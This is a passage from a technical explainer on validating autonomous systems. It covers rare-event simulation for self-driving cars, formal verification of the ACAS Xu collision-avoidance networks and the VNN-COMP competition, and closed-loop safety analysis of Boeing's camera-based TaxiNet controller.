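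The method was checked against 234 million ordinary simulated drives on the 400-metre highway. In 3.15 million drives with trained traffic, the car crashed 3.2 times per thousand drives, about 20,000 times the ordinary rate. After weighting, the results matched those from the ordinary drives in crash rate, mix of crash types and distribution of impact speeds.

This evidence is good but coarse. At the reported rates, the ordinary drives produced only about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the total rate to within about 27% at 90% confidence. That averages about nine crashes for each of the four types, too few to reveal a moderate bias in any one type.

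Feng and colleagues also tested a second driving model in the same traffic without retraining that traffic, and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. A maker that updates its software often could therefore reuse the traffic across releases. But if a release has a new weakness that the trained traffic rarely exposes, the estimate could be precise and still too low. As with adaptive stress testing, engineers would have to reset an adaptive system before each run.

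### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in particle physics, does not need a proposal. Testers simulate a batch of ordinary runs, rank them by how close each came to failure, and keep the closest tenth. They replace the rest with slightly altered copies of the survivors, using random changes that preserve the ordinary probabilities and rejecting any copy that falls back below the level reached. They repeat this until a good share of the runs fail. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept:

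P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

For the normal variable above, a tenth of all draws exceed 1.28. With further levels at 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, a tenth of the draws above each level also exceed the next, and 29% of those above 4.75 exceed 5. The probability of exceeding 5 is therefore 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the draws were independent, estimating this probability with 10% precision would take 5,700 draws per level, or 40,000 in all. The method needs more than that because copies resemble their originals.

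Splitting also depends on near misses leading towards failures. Suppose a car keeps a wide gap in every run except the few in which its software overlooks a vehicle completely. The runs with the smallest gaps may then be unrelated to the crashes, and testers may discard runs that would have ended in a crash.

### Sampling every kind of failure

Engineers may also want examples of failures in proportion to how often each would occur. These follow the failure distribution, which assigns each failing trajectory the probability p(x)/P(failure) and each safe one zero. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) approximates this distribution with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise step by step into samples resembling its training data.

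Their model generates disturbances for a requested robustness value. They simulate the disturbances, measure the robustness actually reached, retrain the model on the runs closest to failure, and request lower values in the next round.

The generated failures were compared with 1,000 failures found by plain sampling. Coverage is the share of these true failures that have a generated failure close by. For a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors, collecting the comparison set took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion model used 100,000 runs. After training, 67% of its samples were failures, and their coverage was 88%. Adaptive stress testing produced failures 91% of the time but covered only 3% of the true ones, as expected, because it searches for the single most likely failure. A method that fits a mixture of two bell curves found no failures.

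Results at a simulated road junction were more mixed. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model for each direction from which a second car could arrive. In the direction with the rarest crashes, 707 million ordinary runs produced 1,028 crashes, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples crashed. In another direction, coverage was only 43%. In a third, 0.48% of samples crashed, about six times the rate in ordinary runs but below the 1.3% from a simpler method. Wang and colleagues chose the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the crash rates do not describe a real car.

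Neither group could have measured coverage without first running enough plain simulations to learn the answer, which is impractical for the systems that most need the method. A collection of failures also does not give the failure probability. Engineers could use the generator as a proposal for importance sampling, but only if they can calculate q(x) for each sample.

### What the number describes

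The basic crash rate in Feng and colleagues' experiment was 1.58 per ten million drives of 400 metres, or about 0.64 per million miles. This is not comparable with the human rate of 1.9 mentioned earlier, which includes snow, junctions and drunk drivers, because the simulation covers two lanes of modelled highway traffic. Feng and colleagues say they mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and leave weather and other conditions to future work.

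The track tests also left out much of perception. The Lincoln received the other cars' positions by radio instead of detecting them, so the tests could not have produced an error like the one in Tempe, where the software kept changing its label for a woman crossing the road.

An estimate depends on the input probabilities, which engineers obtain from expert knowledge or real-world data, as the Stanford AI Lab post explains. Small errors in these probabilities matter most for rare events. If the standard deviation in the bell-curve example were 1.1 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding 5 would be almost ten times higher. Engineers can test how much such errors change the estimate without running new simulations. They can reweight existing runs for a different p, as long as q covered the failures that matter under the new p.

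Developers can measure a simulator's realism by comparing its speeds, gaps and braking with recordings, or by calculating how much probability it assigned to what real drivers did next. A simulator can score well on both measures and still be wrong about crashes. Suppose one in 100,000 real disturbances comes from a distracted driver, and these disturbances have three times the usual standard deviation. The chance of a disturbance exceeding five times the usual standard deviation is then 2.7 times what a normal distribution with the usual spread predicts, but a sample of 10,000 recorded disturbances has only a 10% chance of including one from a distracted driver.

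Simulators that learn from data have this problem too. Wang and colleagues describe two systems, AdvDiffuser and DrivingGen, that train diffusion models on driving logs or video to generate failures, but object that such systems need many records of real failures, which are hard to collect for a new car. A learned simulator must also be validated itself, and it has the least data on the seconds before a crash, which matter most to the estimate. Retraining the simulator changes p, so a maker comparing two releases of its driving software has to run both in the same version of the simulator.

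### When other drivers respond to the car

A simulator that replays recorded traffic fails as soon as the tested car does something the recorded car did not. If the tested car brakes early, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Feng and colleagues' traffic model avoids this because each simulated driver responds to the current positions and speeds. But the model learned those responses from people driving among other people, and position and speed don't indicate whether a car is driving itself, so the model can't capture any difference in how people respond to self-driving cars.

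Suppose drivers cut in front of an ordinary car once every 100 miles, but four times as often in front of a car they know will always give way. If each cut-in is equally risky, the true crash rate from cut-ins is four times what a simulation using the ordinary rate would estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Drivers might also keep further back from a car that brakes unpredictably, which would make the estimate too high.

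Recordings of traffic around an earlier release can correct some of this. They become less reliable when a new release drives differently, or when people have had longer to learn what the car will tolerate.

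## The ACAS Xu networks: proving properties of a neural network

Simulation can miss a kind of failure completely, as it did when the tester in the bell-curve example sampled only one side. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range. Since 2017, researchers have tested it on 45 small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system described earlier.

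### From one table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ACAS Xu lookup table needs over 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. To make each lookup faster, they later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has five inputs:

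- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second

Each network has five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set by training.

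The table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every input between them. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out wrong outputs between the tested points.

They wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy. One is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". With angles in radians, this becomes

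1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
→ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Another is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400
→ the score for "strong right" is the lowest

### Why the problem is hard

Each unit in the networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to get a number z. It then outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), where ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". A unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

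If the set of active units were fixed, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which a verifier (a program that checks such properties) could solve easily. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can be active or inactive, which allows 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations.

To prove a property, the verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the stated range whose output violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

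Katz and colleagues argued that this search is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and "a or b or c" is

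1 − relu(1 − a − b − c)

The output for a clause equals 1 if at least one of its three literals is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the outputs for n clauses gives n only when every clause is satisfied. A fast method for verifying properties of any ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

The construction also has to stop inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The expression printed in the paper doesn't, because it allows 0.5. The argument still works with x − relu(2x − 1), which is zero only at the two ends of that range. Requiring it to be zero therefore leaves only 0 and 1, which stand for false and true.

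### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for deciding whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. The simplex method starts with every variable at zero. Each step moves one out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. The steps repeat until every variable is within bounds or no adjustment can help.

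Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, z before the ReLU and r after it, and lets them disagree temporarily. Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input and two units:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. All variables start at 0, so y is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
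2. Since y = r₁ + r₂, it raises r₁ to 0.5 as well.
3. Now r₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is still 0, so the first unit is inconsistent. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, x becomes 0.5 and z₂ becomes −0.5. The second unit should then output 0, and it does.

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to guess which units were active.

On harder questions, repairing one unit can keep breaking another. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and the unit is linear in each. Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables as it goes, which often shows that other units must always be active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

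The table shows the results for six of the ten properties. Reluplex proved the other four.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear" is not the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close and head-on: not "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
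| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

These times were a big advance. Reluplex answered eight simpler questions, each with a four-hour limit, in 2 to 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of them.

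The two properties failed for different reasons. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so for the 35 networks the error was in the property. In the other counterexample, a network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the team planned to retrain the network.

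Running time depends heavily on the size of the input range. For one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing each input by up to 0.01 would not change the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

### Proving a bound by hand

Most leading verifiers now work by calculating bounds on a network's output. The network above is small enough to serve as an example. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y = relu(x) + relu(−x) stays below 1.5. Since y is the absolute value of x, its true maximum is 1.

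The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each unit separately. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The two units can't both output 1, because one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it ignores that the units share an input.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. In both cases y is below 1.5, so the property holds.

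Linear bounds prove it without splitting. Between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(x) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which gives

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding these gives y ≤ 1. The x terms cancel, because the bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the input.

Bound propagation applies this idea layer by layer. If z lies between −a and b, with a and b positive, then

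relu(z) ≤ b(z + a)/(a + b)

The gap between this line and the true function is largest at z = 0, where it is ab/(a + b). This maximum is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 but only 0.09 for a range from −0.1 to 1. In a deep network, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so the final bound may be too loose to prove anything.

Branch and bound combines linear bounds with case splitting. The verifier calculates linear bounds, and if they do not prove the property, it splits a unit or an input range into two cases and tries again on each. It drops any case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

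The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, runs many of these calculations at once on graphics processors. α denotes the slope in the lower bound relu(z) ≥ αz, which holds for any α between 0 and 1. The program adjusts these slopes to get the tightest result. In the example, using the same slope for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. β denotes the multipliers that bring conditions from earlier splits, such as z ≥ 0, into the linear bounds.

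### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all the programs on computers of equal cost. Each test problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems can total at most six hours. Under the scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing would therefore improve a program's score only if its guesses were right more than about 94% of the time. When programs disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

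Seven programs completed the 2025 competition. The best result on each of the 16 main problem sets earned 100 points, so the maximum was 1,600. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430, PyRAT with 1,228 and CORA with 987.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main sets, or 95%. The table shows its results on some of these and on three of the nine additional sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved | Unsolved |
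|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 153 | 27 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 175 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 | 71 |
| Vision transformers (additional set) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 75 |
| ReluSplitter (additional set) | 13,000 to 625,000 | 171 | 49 |
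| VGGNet16 classifier (additional set) | 138 million | 18 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three programs solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex had taken hours on some and failed to solve others.

The larger networks in this table were not always harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, VGGNet16, but failed on more than a third of those for the small vision transformers. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel change, so most of the network's units could hardly vary. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer set, had also left out the easiest problems.

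*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 programs. α,β-CROWN came first again, and Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A new set of problems in 2026 uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. In preliminary runs, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and timed out on 5%. In one pair of networks, the wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4% versus 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN could prove its answer correct on fewer images (60% versus 66%) and timed out more often (14.3% versus 6.6%).

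### When the network flies the aircraft

All these proofs concern a network's individual outputs. They do not show that an aircraft following the network's advisories avoids a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

Their head-on property shows how large the difference can be. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet, far less than the 500 feet needed to avoid a near collision. If the aircraft are at the same height, the correct advice comes far too late, and preventing the collision depends on the advice given many seconds earlier.

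To prove a property of the closed loop, a verifier calculates reachable sets. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, and uses a model of the aircraft to find every state that could come next. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains a collision, no collision can occur in the model during the period covered.

Calculating these sets exactly is usually too slow, so verifiers use over-approximations, simpler sets that contain every reachable state and some unreachable ones. The extra states carry over to the next step and can accumulate quickly. Suppose a drone is x metres off its path, and at each step a network moves it back by

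u = 0.5 relu(x) − 0.5 relu(−x)

This equals half of x, so the true error halves at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next x, which is x − u, between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculated range grows by half at each step because it includes impossible combinations, such as a drone 1 metre to the right that the network moves further right. After ten steps, the calculated range is ±58 metres, while the true range is about ±1 millimetre.

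Linear bounds avoid this problem here. The bounds relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≥ −x give u ≤ 0.75x + 0.25. The next x is then at least 0.25x − 0.25, which is never below −0.5. By symmetry, the next x is never above 0.5. Since this range lies inside the original one, this one-step calculation proves that the drone can never leave the original range.

Verifiers can also overestimate the range of positions a turning aircraft could occupy. If a verifier encloses the possible positions in a square box and the box rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns, the original box is back in its starting position, but the calculated one is 16 times as wide. CORA reduces this growth by using zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together, which can rotate without needing a larger enclosure. Splitting the starting set into smaller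 pieces also helps, but takes more computing time.

ACAS Xu adds a difficulty because its choice of network depends on the previous advisory. If one set of states could lead to several advisories, the verifier has to follow each one separately. With five possibilities each time, ten decisions could produce nearly 10 million sequences. The model must also allow for what the intruder might do.

Some 2025 competition problems did concern control over time. The safety certificates in the table above describe sets of states that a controlled system should never leave, like the range of ±1 metre in the example. Another group of problems concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80. The systems in these problems had two to six state variables. The simulation used a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's real equations of motion, so the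 proofs cover the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

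*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that floating-point error can undermine a verifier's guarantee in practice. It presented altered images that changed a classifier's answer even though a verifier had declared the classifier robust to those alterations. Numerical differences also affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another.

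Reluplex has this weakness too. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds a millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations on ordinary processors allow for rounding. Another remedy is to prove a stricter property than necessary. Proving that y stays below 1.4 when the required limit is 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.1, which is enough if the rounding error is provably smaller.

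Verifiers also have bugs. One set of problems in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden so that ordinary searches would miss them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples, both programs earned points for these answers.

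When the organisers instead allowed an error of a millionth in checking the counterexamples, the number of wrong answers across the main sets rose from 62 to 495. Of these, 437 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as holding if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they may be wrong. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule, which is good evidence that it is reliable on these problems, though it could still have a bug that they don't trigger.

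The 2026 rules are meant to separate real errors from rounding. A counterexample's input must satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that reported it still earns full points, but the result does not count as evidence against a rival program that reported a proof.

A proof certificate, which is a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check, would reduce the need to trust the verifier. For the hand-worked example, the certificate would list the two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, with a contradiction for each. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, so a violation would need 1.5 ≤ y = x ≤ 1, which is impossible. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities in each case conflict, and it can use exact fractions to do so. Kaulen and colleagues name certificates as a long-term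 goal for the competition. Certificates can be very long when a proof has many cases, and they do not remove the rounding errors the network makes when it runs on an aircraft.

### Properties nobody wrote

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The head-on property described above applies to about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range. This fraction is a crude measure of coverage, because some situations matter far more than others. However, six of the ten original properties also applied to only one network each. A network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

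A broader approach is to compare the networks with the lookup table over the whole input range, since the table already defines the intended advice. This would detect any disagreement with the table, but not mistakes in the table itself. Engineers would still need simulated encounters like those in adaptive stress testing to find out whether the advice works.

### What happens after retraining

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. When Katz and colleagues retrained the network that disagreed with the table, none of the proofs about the old version, including the proof of the head-on property, would have applied to the new one. The maker therefore has to check every property again after retraining a network.

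For networks this small, repeating the proofs is the easiest answer. The 2025 time limits for all 186 ACAS Xu problems add up to six hours, which even a maker releasing weekly updates could afford. For larger networks, incremental verification tries to save time by reusing parts of the old proof. Suppose retraining changes the small network from earlier to

y = 1.1 relu(x) + 0.95 relu(−x)

The verifier can reuse the split that worked before instead of searching for a new one. If x ≥ 0, y is at most 1.1, and if x ≤ 0, y is at most 0.95, so y still stays below 1.5. This works best when the new weights are close to the old ones. A network retrained from scratch may need completely different splits.

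A verifier can also prove a property for a range of weights in advance. If both weights in the example lie between 0.8 and 1.2, y never exceeds 1.2, so the proof covers every update within that range. The 2026 version of NNV, one of the competing programs, can handle uncertain weights. This approach is the most promising for an adaptive system, because the system could not stop for a new proof each time its weights changed in flight. It would need a reliable limit on how far the weights could change, and a range wide enough for useful adaptation might make the bounds too loose to prove the property.

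ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but the property becomes harder to prove. α,β-CROWN failed on 49 of the 220 ReluSplitter problems, which include both rewritten and original networks. An update might therefore leave a network's behaviour unchanged but make the property too hard for a verifier to prove.

### The distance to a driving model

Alpamayo 1, an open driving model that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. That is roughly 770,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network and 72 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2025 competition.

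The properties differ even more than the sizes. An ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances and speeds, because each input has a clear physical meaning. Competition problems with camera images usually cover tiny changes to one picture. In one set, based on images of indoor scenes, the camera moves by as little as 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the set's 100 problems, but a car's camera moves much further than that between frames.

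## TaxiNet: checking a controller that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing developed to guide an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It is a research prototype that Boeing did not intend for service. The network uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline (the heading error). A simple controller turns these estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

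The safety property is easy to write. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used two limits supplied by Boeing, which in signal temporal logic become

G(|cross-track error| ≤ 8 m and |heading error| ≤ 35°)

TaxiNet's inputs are much harder to describe than those of an ACAS Xu network. A proof about an ACAS Xu network starts from ranges for five physical quantities, but TaxiNet's input is a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Most combinations of those numbers look like random speckle, and no formula identifies the ones that a camera on a taxiway could produce. A verifier that covered every combination would report failures on images that no camera will ever take, while one that covered only tiny changes to a single photograph would not account for a change in the weather.

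Researchers have replaced the missing formula with a flight simulator, a second neural network that generates runway images, or a table of how often TaxiNet is wrong.

### Searching through simulated weather

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, produced their images with the flight simulator X-Plane. They described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, in which one line of code can place the aircraft anywhere up to 8 metres from the centreline. The VerifAI toolkit then picked scenes, ran them in the simulator and calculated a robustness value for each. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where the gaps might be.

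The scenes differed in the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, which ranged from 6 am to 6 pm. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started further away, the researchers tested a weaker requirement, that the aircraft come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the run.

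The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the robustness values against each condition showed that TaxiNet tracked the centreline badly in the dim early morning and veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

It also did badly between 2 and 3 pm under clear skies, although the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of TaxiNet's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

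They then retrained the network on new simulated pictures.

| Training pictures | Runs that complied | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More pictures of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network improved at the crossing but did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. The researchers also trained the randomly trained network further on extra pictures of the crossing, and its compliance fell from 82% to 73%. Engineers therefore have to repeat all tests after retraining, just as they have to repeat proofs. The test runs also used the same simulator and runway as the training pictures, so the 86% may not hold at another airport or with a real camera. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure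 rate far too high for a safety-critical system.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Simulation can test the controller on only a sample of pictures. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) sought a guarantee for a whole range of pictures in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They trained a generator, a neural network that draws a runway picture from four numbers. Two are the cross-track and heading errors. The other two, called latent variables, account for differences between pictures with the same errors, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator pictures by competing with a second network that tried to tell those pictures from generated ones, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network.

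They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs, each with a known range, so existing verifiers can handle it.

To make this practical, they used a much smaller controller than Boeing's 24-layer network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists their simplifications, which included shrinking the pictures to 8 × 16 grey pixels and replacing the original generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it.

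Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle φ that any generated picture could cause. A model of the aircraft's motion then gave the next cross-track error p and heading error θ:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and Δt is the time step. With these values, steering at a small angle for one second turns the aircraft by about that angle.

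Suppose a cell covers cross-track errors from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and heading errors from 0 to 0.5 degrees, and the generated pictures produce steering angles between −2 and −1 degrees. One second later, the aircraft is between 2.0 and 2.24 metres from the centreline, with a heading error between −2 and −0.5 degrees. Every cell that overlaps this range is a possible next cell. If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges are over-approximations.

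The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

These guarantees apply only to pictures the generator can produce. To check how well it covers real ones, the researchers measured the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator could produce. This exposed a bad candidate generator that produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would not have accounted for the dashes. But the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded the outer part of the two latent variables' range from the proof, 36% of the possible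 combinations, because the generator produced flawed pictures there.

The proof also does not cover noise in individual pixels, because the generator does not produce it. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had built the same small controller for *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) and found sequences of pixel noise that steered the aircraft off the runway. *SAVER* (2024) later added random noise to every pixel in the same taxiing task. An aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline was less than 90% likely to be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres.

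### A table of errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues left pictures out of their model. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test pictures with known positions and counted its answers. They used three classes for heading, with class 0 meaning no significant error.

| True class | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

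Each row of the table gives the probabilities of TaxiNet's answers when the aircraft is in a particular state. The controller's response to each answer and the resulting movement are known, so the table determines the probability of moving from any state to any other. PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The table's size depends only on the number of states, so the method works for networks of any size.

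The percentages are estimates. TaxiNet never reported class 2 for the 2,101 pictures in class 1, but by the rule of three the true probability of this error could be as high as 0.14%. To allow for this uncertainty, the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the final result.

The model also treats errors in successive pictures as independent once the aircraft's state is known, which is a more serious problem. Suppose TaxiNet misreads 5% of pictures taken at the centre of the taxiway and 10% of those taken at the edge. A misreading at the centre moves the aircraft to the edge, and a misreading at the edge takes it off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, an aircraft starting at the centre has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% risk of leaving the taxiway in two steps. But suppose a shadow causes every misreading at the centre and is still in view in the next picture, where it causes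 another misreading 80% of the time. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, eight times as high.

The error table can be the same whether the errors are independent or caused by the shadow. If 5% of the edge pictures contain the shadow, TaxiNet could misread 80% of those and 6.3% of the rest, and the average would still be 10%. Separately sampled pictures can't show whether errors are independent, so engineers need consecutive pictures from the same run. In 10,000 runs, about 500 would have a misreading at the centre. About 50 of those would have a second misreading if errors are independent, compared with 400 if the shadow causes them.

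One remedy is to make a separate table for each condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's test pictures into bright and dark. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started centred and straight.

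| Light | Worst-case chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
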